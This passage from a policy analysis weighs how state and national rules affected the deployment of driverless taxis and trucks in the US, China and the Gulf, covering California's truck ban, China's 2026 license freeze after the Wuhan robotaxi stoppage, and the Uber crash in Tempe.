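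Relocation causes a further error. If two states have 100 cars each and one passes a law that draws 40 cars from the other, the formula gives an effect of (140 − 100) − (60 − 100) = 80 cars, even though the law added none to the total.

A more basic problem is that a handful of companies did most of the driving, and each made one national plan. Four companies probably ran most of Arizona's 600 or so test cars in March 2018. If Waymo had picked a different suburb in 2016, the estimated effect of AV laws nationwide could have changed. Standard statistical tests would treat the fifty states as independent cases and make the result look far more certain than it is.

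The laws also depended partly on companies' plans. Wagner noted that Nevada and California wrote their first rules at least partly because companies were already testing there or seemed about to. If a company that already plans to enter a state asks for a law first, the law will seem to have attracted it, and the estimate of its effect will be too high. If a state with no industry passes a law in the hope of getting one and no company comes, the estimate will be too low. Researchers could check for the first problem by looking for states where AV growth began before the law passed, but most states had no AVs to count in those years.

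The result also depends on when a study ends. A study of Florida that ended in 2022 would have found no public driverless taxi service, while one that ended in September 2026 would have found it in Miami, Orlando and Tampa. By then, few states without any AV law would remain for comparison. Stinnesbeck had already counted 21 states with AV legislation in late 2017, although some of those laws only ordered a study.

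Comparing one company's preparations in different cities avoids some of these problems, because the software and management are the same. Waymo took its first public riders in Dallas in February 2026, about seven months after announcing its plans for the city. In Denver, this took about 12 months. Denver's winter and the new vehicle used there probably explain the difference, which was not due to a long permit review like California's. The difference is about as large as the longest delay the CPUC could have caused in San Diego, so a few launches are not enough to show how much a permit requirement delays a launch.

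## Places where a rule kept driverless vehicles out

Florida got a driverless taxi service more than six years after legalizing driverless cars, and Michigan, which has also legalized them, still has none. The opposite case, in which a company has vehicles ready and only a rule keeps them off the road, is harder to identify because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. Two signs of such a case are that the company runs the same vehicles in a similar place with different rules, and that it arrives soon after the rule changes.

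### Why truck developers tested in Texas

Until April 28, 2026, California barred self-driving vehicles that weighed 10,001 pounds or more. The ban covered both deployment and testing, even with a safety driver aboard. Developers of self-driving cars never faced such a broad ban in the state. The California DMV put off rules for heavy vehicles in 2015 and, according to its published timeline, released a draft in August 2024. It revised the draft three times before the state approved it in April 2026.

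Texas passed a law in 2017 that gave autonomous trucks a legal way to operate. Governing's *Regulatory Landscapes Determine Paths for AV Futures* quotes Darran Anderson of the state's transportation department as saying that Texas legislation had "pretty much opened up the door to any type deployment." The state also set up a task force with truck operators to settle practical matters, such as how police should handle a truck with no driver.

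Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas*, which summarizes a 2023 Bloomberg report, names Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik as developers that took their testing to Texas. The headline overstates the move, because the companies took their road testing to Texas but not necessarily their engineers. Aurora is based in Pittsburgh, and Kodiak still has an office in Mountain View, California.

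Texas also had better roads for driverless trucks. Jalopnik describes its highways as mostly flat and empty, with good visibility on most days, so a truck developer might have started there regardless of the law. The delivery company Nuro, also from Mountain View, gave both legal and practical reasons for launching in Houston. Its head of state policy, Katie Stevens, told Governing that Texas explicitly authorized AVs and offered a path to commercial service, and she also mentioned the flat land, the 6,200 miles of roads and the variety of customers. Nuro's small vehicles fell below California's weight limit, so unlike the truck companies, it could have chosen California.

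The best evidence that the ban kept trucks out is that companies began testing them soon after it ended. By July 29, 2026, three months after the ban ended, Aurora had applied to test in California with drivers (Aurora, 2026). By mid-August the DMV had issued its first heavy-truck permits to Aurora and Kodiak, and Kodiak was running a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). In September Kodiak began carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*).

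Kodiak wanted to drive in California and did so within months of being allowed to, which is strong evidence that the ban had pushed some of its testing elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for Aurora, which had no home fleet in California to move, and weaker still for Gatik, which was not among the first permit holders.

### Eight years from the Texas law to driverless freight

Aurora began commercial driverless runs in May 2025, about eight years after Texas passed its law allowing driverless vehicles. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls these runs the first driverless commercial trucking operations on US public roads. For most of that time, the law allowed driverless trucks, but the trucks were not ready. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, notes that many truck start-ups and research projects failed in the early 2020s, when they could already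 have tested in Texas.

Business partners can be stricter than the state. A couple of weeks after Aurora's launch, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs. Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora got around this by buying trucks from another maker, International, and paying a contractor to fit them with its system.

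Kodiak has taken longer to reach the highway. In early September 2026, it said its safety case for driverless long-haul freight was 93 percent complete (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak*, 2026). Its trucks were running between Dallas and Houston with an observer aboard who did not take control, and it planned to remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the highway debut as approaching. Kodiak does have driverless trucks at Atlas Energy Solutions, an oilfield supplier, where Heavy Duty Trucking counted 10 in late 2025.

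| Fleet | Latest count | Anyone aboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, highway freight | 25 trucks in July 2026 | Nobody at the wheel of the new International trucks, of which there were a handful |
| Kodiak, work for Atlas Energy Solutions | 10 trucks in late 2025 | No |
| Kodiak, Dallas–Houston | No published count | Observer, to be removed by the end of 2026 |

Aurora's 25 trucks therefore do not all run with empty cabs. The company planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, about eight times its July fleet. The investor site AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock* lists 12 routes in the spring of 2026, including Dallas to Laredo and Dallas to Oklahoma City. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora's second driverless route, the 600-mile run from Fort Worth to El Paso, is hard for one human driver to finish in a day.

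Aurora's driverless mileage rose from about 100,000 in the autumn of 2025 to more than 250,000 in January 2026, and Paxton puts it at 440,000 by June. AllInvestView reports that one customer's Aurora trucks average more than 4,000 miles a week each. Two trucks at that pace would cover 440,000 miles in a little over a year, so the service is still very small.

Aurora earned $2 million in revenue and lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026. Texas's permissive law allowed the company to operate there, but investors funded the eight years of work.

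### California's truck rules and the fight over them

The 2026 rules let truck companies into California in stages. Covington explains that a heavy vehicle needs a million test miles before driverless commercial deployment, and that 200,000 of them must be in California. The other 800,000 can be driven elsewhere, so a company that spent years testing in Texas does not have to start again.

Ten trucks that each drive 4,000 miles a week would cover the 200,000 California miles in five weeks. The DMV's review of the safety case could take much longer, as could any further permits. Under the first permits, a safety driver must stay at the wheel, and trucks may not use roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less except on a direct route between destinations.

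The main opponent of driverless trucks in California is the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. It campaigned for a bill to require a human in every heavy autonomous truck. The state Senate passed the bill in September 2023, but an adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom called it inflexible. The bill did not stop the DMV from writing rules that lead to trucks with nobody aboard.

On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California asked a court in Alameda County to repeal those rules. According to Popa, the union argues that the DMV failed to study and publish the economic effects and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. The union also says around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). If the court agrees with the procedural argument, the DMV might have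 to redo part of its work, and the new permits could lose their legal basis.

### Whether the ban slowed driverless trucks everywhere

California's ban alone probably did little to slow the leading developers of driverless trucks, because they could operate in Texas and would have had other places to go without Texas. Alabama, for example, allows commercial vehicles to run with nobody aboard if a remote driver can operate them, according to Dentons' *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US* (2026). A map in *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) shows that 26 states allowed full deployment of AVs in April 2026.

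Driverless trucks needed permission in at least one state, though not in any particular one. If every state had restricted automated trucks as California did, Aurora could not have started running driverless trucks in May 2025. California issued its first permits for testing automated trucks with a driver aboard in August 2026, and Aurora would have reached that date without any automated driving on public roads. It could have recorded human truckers and used simulators and private tracks, but it would have had to do most of its road testing after that. The delay would probably have been several years.

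A single state's ban could matter more for trucks than for taxis, because a taxi service can work within one city but freight crosses state lines. More than half of the roughly 370-mile drive from Phoenix to Los Angeles is in California. Under California's ban, a carrier would have needed a human driver for that part, which would have removed much of the saving on the whole trip. A ban in a state with large ports and farms therefore makes driverless trucks less valuable in neighboring states too.

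California's ban on driverless trucks has not limited the industry so far. Aurora said in July 2026 that customers had claimed all 200 trucks it planned to have by the end of the year. The company was short of trucks rather than routes, and access to California would not have given it more trucks. The ban would have mattered more if companies had fleets of thousands.

### Tesla in Austin and the Bay Area

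Tesla offers rides in both Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, so comparing the two holds the company constant while the rules differ. But the streets also differ, and Tesla can put its better cars or more staff in either place.

Tesla needed no state permit in Texas until September 1, 2025. California requires DMV permits for each stage, and the CPUC's approval before Tesla can charge for driverless rides. The law therefore requires a person at the wheel in the Bay Area until the DMV grants Tesla a driverless permit. An employee in a car in Austin would be there for Tesla's own reasons, such as doubts about the software or fear of a crash.

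California's rules could account for a gap of a year or two between the cities. Waymo waited 22 months for CPUC approval after the DMV approved its deployment. The mileage requirement accounts for much less of the gap, since a large fleet can meet it in a few weeks. If Tesla had a system ready to drive Bay Area streets unsupervised, it would have good reason to apply for permits early and move through the process quickly. A company that delays its application is more likely to lack enough evidence that its cars are safe, or to prefer spending its effort elsewhere.

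Neither state can remove the federal limit on Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA is investigating the car's use in Austin. A car can comply with Texas law and still break a federal rule, so differences between permissive and strict states don't fully explain Tesla's case.

Tesla has not fully used the permissions it already holds, including one from Nevada for up to 5,000 cars. If its driverless service stays small in Nevada and Texas, Tesla's readiness and supply of cars will explain its limited deployment better than California's permits do. For now, the comparison is only moderate evidence that rules affected access in the Bay Area. It provides almost no evidence about how fast the leading technology advanced, since Tesla could develop its system in Austin whatever California did.

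Texas, by contrast, has a permit requirement that did not hold companies back. It was introduced in 2025, after the companies had arrived, and they kept expanding. Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026, and Aurora put its second generation of trucks on the road in July. The July launch is better evidence than the February openings because a new permit program takes time to set up.

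### New York and Washington, DC

New York law long required drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which ruled out driverless cars. In 2017 legislators used the state budget to suspend that requirement for testing, but they added conditions that Eno Center for Transportation's *Striking a Balance* (2017) describes as stricter than any before. Developers had to pay for a police escort on every test and submit the date, time, roads and distance of each trip in advance, with the distance accurate to a tenth of a mile. By June 2017 the state had approved only Audi.

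The Eno Center for Transportation estimated what the escort would have cost Waymo if it had driven its 2016 California miles in New York. The state charged $92.73 an hour and 53.5 cents a mile, which comes to about $2.1 million for 635,868 miles. Because most of the charge was hourly, a mile cost $4.24 at 25 miles an hour but $2.22 at 55. Testing in dense city traffic, the main reason to test in New York, was therefore the most expensive kind. Waymo could have afforded the escort, but a start-up might not have been able to.

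The escort made testing more expensive, but requiring a person in the car ruled out driverless service. New York still required a person in the car in about June 2023.

Washington, DC, also keeps driverless vehicles out, because its interim permit program requires a safety driver in every AV. Companies can log miles and map the streets there, but they cannot offer the driverless service that makes the technology worth buying, so they have to pay for both the technology and a driver.

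The federal SELF DRIVE Act or the pilot program that Duffy proposed could change both places' rules. However, Dentons lists federal override of state law among the disputes that have stalled past bills, and calls passage uncertain. Until Congress acts, opening either city to driverless service is mainly a local decision.

How long these rules delayed service depends on when a company could otherwise have started. Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. If it could have handled New York's traffic then, the rule there has delayed service by more than three years. But New York gets snow, and Waymo first opened in a city with hard winters, Denver, in September 2026. If it needed its winter-ready car first, the rule has delayed service by only about three months so far. Washington's winters are milder, and Waymo opened in Atlanta in June 2025, so a delay of about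 a year and a half is plausible there.

These are estimates of local access, and the evidence that some was lost is fairly good. New York is a huge taxi market, and Waymo has entered dense cities that required permits when it could get them. How long access was lost is much less certain, since Waymo might have launched in other cities first even without the rule.

The rules probably also shifted cars to other cities. If Waymo had sent 500 of its roughly 3,500 cars to New York, other cities would have had fewer, and the total number of rides might have changed little. The rules likely have little effect on how fast the leading companies advance, because companies can still learn from New York's traffic with someone at the wheel. They can't learn there how pedestrians, police and passengers respond to a car with no driver, but they can learn much of that in San Francisco.

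### What the barred places lost besides time

A delay can become a permanent loss if the industry settles elsewhere. Trucking in California is the best test of this, and the early signs are reassuring for the state. Kodiak had trucks near its home office within four months of the rule change. But it still chose Dallas–Houston for its first driverless highway service, and Texas has the customers, the routes, and companies and police that have dealt with each other for years. California may end up with a large market for driverless freight but a smaller share of the operating jobs.

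California's ban may also have kept some driving jobs for longer, which was the Teamsters' aim. The number was small, at least until 2026. If one truck that runs day and night replaces three drivers, Aurora's 25 trucks would replace 75, and only some of those would have worked in California. The union's figure of 400,000 jobs refers to a much later stage of deployment, and the ban could have protected those jobs only if it lasted until then.

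California gained from waiting because its officials could watch driverless trucks operate in Texas before writing their own rules. It is unclear how much they used this opportunity, since most of the new requirements extend the system the state already had for cars. California gave up little by waiting, partly because Texas was willing to go first. If Texas had also waited, California's officials would have had no driverless trucks to watch.

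Allowing driverless cars in New York later would not undo any injuries they could have prevented in the meantime. Over 15 million miles, about a year's driving for 300 robotaxis, human drivers would have injured about 11 people at the national rate. If the robotaxis reduced injuries by 68 percent, the reduction IIHS found in Waymo's police-reportable crashes elsewhere, they would have prevented about seven of those injuries. New York's dense streets could make that number higher or lower. If the same 300 cars prevented as many injuries in Phoenix or Atlanta instead, the net loss would be zero, because New York's rule would have changed only who was protected.

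## China's competing cities and its national freeze of 2026

In the spring of 2026, after more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan, China's national government reportedly suspended new AV licenses in every mainland city. When New York and Washington, DC, kept driverless cars out, companies could run them in Phoenix or Austin instead, but Chinese companies had no such alternative at home. The suspension is the nearest real example of a nationwide restriction, although it lasted only about three months.

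### A permit regime that cities run

In mainland China, three ministries set a national framework that took effect on September 1, 2021, and local governments decide which companies may use which roads. The mainland has no permissive jurisdictions in the sense used here. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its compiler wrote with the help of language models and checked with experts in China, describes the main rules.

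A company starts with road testing. It can then move to "demonstration application," in which its cars carry people or goods on a trial basis. Many local rules add "demonstration operation," in which robotaxis can carry paying passengers on approved roads, though the service is legally still a limited trial. The city's industry, transport and police departments usually review applications together. For full commercial operation, Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require the car model to be in the industry ministry's national catalog and the operator to have a transport license.

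China still has no national AV law. In the law review article *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, Yu, Zhu and Zheng argue that cities should legislate first because the technology is immature and officials have seen few accidents and disputes to learn from. They also expect competition between local governments to help the industry. Baidu and Huawei supported some of the research behind the article. In August 2026, the national legislature published a draft revision of the road traffic law with nine articles on AVs, one of which would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an unsafe system.

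### Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan

The city of Beijing issued China's first rules for road tests in 2017 and gave its first permits to Baidu. After setting up a special policy zone in 2021, it let companies charge for rides. Until its AV law took effect in April 2025, the city relied on administrative documents, which officials can change quickly but which give companies little certainty.

Shenzhen legislated much sooner. As a special economic zone, it may adapt national law, and in June 2022 its legislature passed China's first local AV law, which covers matters ranging from testing and registration to liability after a crash.

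In August 2022, Baidu received permission to run paid rides in Wuhan with no staff in the car. By the time the city's autonomous vehicle law took effect in March 2025, Baidu had built its largest Chinese operation there. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the service area was 3,000 square kilometers, that rides peaked at 20 per car per day, and that each car covered its own costs.

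As in the American states, the earliest law did not bring the largest service. This is partly because Chinese cities could approve a service before they had a law. Wuhan's willingness to approve a large area probably mattered more to Baidu than any law.

### Starting from zero in each city

Chinese cities compete openly for the industry. Yu and colleagues list Beijing's national firsts, including tests at rush hour and paid rides. *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026), by Shanghai's working group on AV testing (上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组), gives the city's own list, which includes motorway tests in heavy traffic and licenses for driverless tests.

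Some of this is advertising. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026), an action plan from the city's industry commission, sets a target of more than 5,000 kilometers of roads open to AVs by 2027. Shanghai had already met that target when it published the plan in January. It had opened 5,239 kilometers by the end of 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026).

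Competing cities can mean repeated work for a small company. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (Wu and Liu, 2021) describes PerceptIn, a start-up founded in 2016 that builds low-speed driverless vehicles. In 2017 test permits hardly existed in China, and some start-ups tested on highways or in rural areas without them. PerceptIn kept to factories and school campuses, where it needed only the property manager's consent. After a month and a half of testing, it joined a pilot program in Shenzhen, and another six months passed before it could file its first application for a test permit. In another city, the whole process would "start from zero."

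PerceptIn spent 42 percent of its annual budget on regulatory matters, compared with an average of 13 percent for software companies. That figure covers work in China, Europe, Japan and the United States, so it doesn't measure the burden of Chinese rules alone. The company had to deal with American cities one at a time, and its California test data gave it no advantage when it applied in Indiana. Japan's process took more than 12 months, but the company did not have to repeat the initial certification at its second site. Wu and Liu worked for the company and wanted simpler rules, but their account is useful because it separates how long one approval takes from how many a company needs.

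The rules have become clearer since then, though companies still have local requirements to meet. The detailed 2026 rules of Pingshan, one district of Shenzhen, generally require:

- 15,000 kilometers of road testing in the district before a company's first activity with an empty driver's seat, which up to five matching cars may share
- 8,000 kilometers of driverless testing before the first driverless demonstration
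- 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of driverless demonstration by each car before the first driverless commercial pilot

A company with five cars, each driving 160 kilometers a day, could finish all three of Pingshan's requirements in about five weeks if the cars may share the second requirement as well as the first. The first two requirements total about 14,000 miles, roughly a seventh of what California requires of a light vehicle before deployment. But meeting Pingshan's requirements can lead to deployment in only part of one city, rather than a whole state.

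A large company can meet such requirements in many places at once. A small one may have only five cars, so it would need most of a year to meet them in ten cities, even if officials approved its papers the day they arrived. Some governments have begun to reduce the repetition. Beijing and Shenzhen have provisions for recognizing test results from other places, and Yantai halves its mileage requirement for low-speed vehicles already approved for commercial demonstrations elsewhere.

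### Does tolerance of failure make China faster?

American supporters of looser rules often warn that China will pull ahead, as Mahoning Matters' *Autonomous vehicles run into trouble in world's largest AV market* notes. The best argument for their view is that developers in China may recover more easily from serious failures. Uber's program stopped everywhere after its car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Cruise did not survive the aftermath of one crash in San Francisco. In Wuhan, more than 100 cars failed in one evening, yet Baidu was carrying passengers there again about four months later, and its rivals kept operating throughout. A city that has invested in attracting developers has reason to give them a second chance. If developers expect to survive their mistakes, they can put more cars on the road earlier and find rare problems sooner.

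Comparing Wuhan with the Uber and Cruise cases is unfair to American regulators, because the police reported no injuries in Wuhan. A closer match is the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at intersections whose traffic lights had failed. Waymo suspended its service for a day, and Mahoning Matters describes the local response as muted and reports no federal one. China responded far more severely to a similar failure, and stopped issuing licenses for the second time in about two years. In 2024 Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's cars would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze approvals for several months, until early 2025.

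The latest figures do not show China ahead of Waymo either.

| Company | Fleet | Driverless distance |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 3,500 (August 2026) | More than 220 million miles (August 2026) |
| Baidu | Hundreds in China (April 2026) | About 150 million miles (second-quarter 2026 results) |
| Pony.ai | More than 1,700 worldwide (May 2026) | No comparable figure |
| WeRide | About 1,000 in China (April 2026) | No comparable figure |

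Baidu reports more than 240 million driverless kilometers (about 150 million miles), roughly two-thirds of Waymo's 220 million miles. Its total autonomous distance of more than 350 million kilometers includes driving with a person in the car ready to take over if needed. Baidu also started later, receiving its permission in Wuhan 22 months after Waymo's public opening in Phoenix.

China has more large operators than the United States. Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu together run roughly as many cars as Waymo, while most American driverless miles come from Waymo alone. EVMagz (2026), a trade site, reports that Baidu gave 3.2 million rides in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Competition among cities may have helped the three Chinese companies grow at once, but it is less clear that it made the technology improve faster.

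### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service (Luobo Kuaipao in Chinese) began to stop in Wuhan's traffic, some of them on elevated roads. Traffic police said that reports began at 8:57 p.m., according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The police preliminarily found a system fault and said that passengers had left the cars safely. Press reports put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

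Passengers gave different accounts of the rescue. One told Chinese media that the emergency button connected him to an agent within seconds and that the door opened normally. Another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Some reportedly stayed in their cars for up to 90 minutes. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, also mentions reports of a rear-end collision.

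An industry insider quoted in the Chinese press thought the cars had probably encountered something unexpected and made the safe stop expected of a Level 4 car. Such a stop is sensible for one car but can block a city when a hundred cars make it together, according to the Chinese technology site 36Kr, cited in the Korean article. Tests of a single car would not reveal this problem, which is the kind Koopman expects as fleets grow.

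Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that the company had suspended all its robotaxis in Wuhan. On April 2, a city transport official said that an investigation had begun and the city would publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the changes it had made. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether a stricter review before March could have prevented the failure. Wuhan already had a permit system, and its officials had approved the service.

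### What the government announced and what the press reported

The government has confirmed much less about the freeze than the press has reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Baidu's cars stop in Wuhan | Police notice; the number of cars comes from the press |
| April 14 | Three ministries order local self-inspections | Official statement |
| April 29 | News of a halt to new AV licenses | Bloomberg, from unnamed people |
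| Late July | Approvals resume | Press reports, including one of a new license in Shenzhen |
| August 3 | Baidu's service returns to parts of Wuhan | Press reports and riders' accounts |

After the meeting on April 14, the ministries told local authorities to look for problems, supervise tests more closely and improve their emergency response. The official account, published by the Hunan provincial government as *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), does not mention a halt to licenses. Bloomberg reported a halt two weeks later, citing people who were not authorized to speak publicly. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carries the Bloomberg report, which says companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. In *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after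 Baidu outage*, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the news and that the ministries did not respond to its questions.

Later reporting supports Bloomberg's account. EVMagz, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, wrote in the spring that many new robotaxis could not enter passenger service. It also reported that regulators had been more measured than some in the industry had expected. A freeze on licenses therefore very likely happened, but its exact start and terms are uncertain.

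### What the freeze did and did not stop

Existing services outside Wuhan continued. Pony.ai said its cars were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen and that preparations in two more cities were on schedule. WeRide also reported normal operations in China.

The companies also kept acquiring cars. By May 24, Pony.ai's worldwide fleet was about 250 cars larger than in its 2025 annual report, and the company had raised its year-end target to 3,500. WeRide added about 200 cars in China between late March and the end of April. Since many new cars could not carry passengers, these fleet counts overstate how much service grew, and fleet size is an especially poor measure of local access during a freeze.

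If all 200 of WeRide's new cars had stood idle from April 29 to July 23, and each could have given 20 rides a day, the company would have lost about 340,000 rides. That is a rough upper limit on its loss, and about a tenth of the rides Baidu provided in the first quarter. Residents of Wuhan lost more, because the country's largest driverless service disappeared for four months.

Local officials kept writing rules, evidently expecting licensing to resume. On May 6, Chongqing's economy and information technology commission (重庆市经济和信息化委员会) issued *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (2026), which sets out how companies may test on the city's motorways. Shenzhen amended its 2022 law on May 25, and Pingshan's detailed rules took effect on May 28.

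WeRide's chief executive, Han Xu, said regulation should distinguish more between companies according to their safety records. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the freeze did penalize Baidu's competitors for Baidu's failure.

### Licenses return

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on July 23 that approvals had resumed after several months. The developer Momenta obtained a license to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). The freeze had lasted 85 days if it began with Bloomberg's report, or 100 days if it began with the ministries' meeting.

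A week later, the government issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027. The systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that people must be able to switch them off. The standard replaces a voluntary version from 2024, so it was not simply a reaction to Wuhan. Shanghai's October rules seem to reflect the lessons of March more closely. They require a company to send someone to the scene within 15 minutes if its driverless test car breaks down and cannot continue.

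Baidu returned to Wuhan cautiously. Press reports on August 3 said that riders could again order cars in three districts. FintecDaily found that riders in the city's economic development zone completed trips, but those in Caidian, another of the three, waited a long time without getting a car. The service avoided the busy center, where a rider who had lost it on April 1 still did not have it back.

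Elsewhere the expansion resumed. In October, Xpeng, a maker of electric cars, announced that it had a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). By the end of that month, Caixin's *自动驾驶如何走出“试验田* (2026) reported that companies were expanding their fleets faster. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* (2026) describes all those licenses as issued in 2026, but the number is more likely a running total. If they had all been issued that year, the freeze would hardly have interrupted licensing.

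A restriction by one American state can also affect service in other states. On November 17, Waymo halted freeway rides across the United States after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). Waymo extended the halt to other states even though they had not ordered it to stop.

### Whether the freeze moved cars abroad

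Because no mainland city was issuing new licenses, companies could relocate only by going abroad. Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai all expanded outside the mainland in 2026, but the freeze is unlikely to be the reason, given the dates of their plans.

| Company and place | Early public step | Months before Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide, United Arab Emirates | National license, July 2023 | 33 |
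| Pony.ai, Saudi Arabia | $100 million investment from the Neom development project, October 2023 | 30 |
| Baidu, Hong Kong | Pilot license, November 2024 | 17 |
| Baidu, Dubai | Agreement with the transport authority, March 2025 | 13 |
| Baidu, Switzerland | Partnership with PostBus, October 2025 | 6 |
| Baidu, London | Trials announced by Uber and Lyft, December 2025 | 4 |

TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported on July 29 that Baidu was beginning its London tests with Lyft's European subsidiary, FreeNow. Baidu was also working there with Uber and planned to serve the public in 2027. Britain's timetable explains the tests better than the freeze does, although they came just after it. In 2025 the British government had said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis from the spring of 2026.

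Hong Kong has its own traffic laws and licensing. Lam (2026), in *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials*, reported that the city had issued seven pilot licenses for 63 vehicles by June. Testing there grew during the mainland freeze, but on a very small scale, and Baidu had been testing in the city for more than a year.

Three months is also too short for most companies to move abroad. PerceptIn needed more than seven months to get through the approval process in one European city. A company that started looking abroad when it heard of the freeze in April would probably still have been preparing its application when Chinese licenses returned. London and Hong Kong drive on the left, so companies could not simply ship idle cars there from Wuhan.

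Data rules make it even harder for Chinese developers to move abroad. China's 2026 guidelines on sending automotive data overseas cover training data, algorithms and maps, and some transfers need a security assessment. A developer can open a taxi service overseas more easily than it can move its engineering there.

The earlier freeze is a more plausible cause of expansion abroad. Baidu received its Hong Kong license while mainland approvals were on hold in late 2024, and signed its Dubai agreement a few months later. Negotiations for both had probably started before the freeze, and WeRide was in the Emirates well before either freeze. Still, two suspensions in two years give Chinese companies a reason to want customers in more than one country. The effect may appear in plans made after 2026, so the number of cars moved during those three months may be a poor measure of it.

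### What the Gulf states added

Gulf governments wanted these companies and helped them enter. Dubai aims to make a quarter of all trips driverless by 2030, and its agreement with Baidu called for at least 1,000 cars by 2028. WeRide and Uber opened a service in Abu Dhabi in December 2024 with safety operators aboard and began paid driverless rides there in November 2025. The authorities still license operators, so the Gulf has a welcoming permit system rather than permissive rules.

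Because Abu Dhabi welcomed the companies, its residents got driverless taxis earlier than they otherwise would have. The companies gained investment and a market where taxi fares are higher than in Chinese cities. WeRide and its rivals have yet to make a profit, so this income could help pay for development.

The Gulf probably contributed less to the technology itself. Baidu was running paid driverless rides in Wuhan more than three years before WeRide did so in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese companies still did most of their driving in China. Heat, dust and unfamiliar traffic give engineers new cases to study, but the companies had already learned to operate driverless cars. A longer Chinese freeze would change the Gulf's role, because companies that already hold permits there could send new cars to the Gulf instead of leaving them parked in China.

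## Crashes and safety under loose and strict rules

China stopped issuing new licenses to any company because of one company's failure in Wuhan. In the United States, two crashes helped to end the companies' programs, and each state acted only against the company involved. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, which had almost no rules for tests with a safety driver. A Cruise car dragged a woman along a street in California, which had reviewed the company and given it permits. Two crashes are far too few to show which kind of rule is safer, but the investigations show what each state knew beforehand and what it did afterward.

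### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's own self-driving system, was driving itself at about the speed limit of 45 miles an hour, with a safety driver at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

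| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software switches its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and other |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | The safety driver looks up |
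| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 miles an hour |

The car detected the woman well before it had to brake, since it could have stopped from 45 miles an hour in about 95 feet at the hardest braking Uber's software allowed. But Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path.

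Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected dangers that were not there, and they relied on the safety driver to act in real emergencies. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

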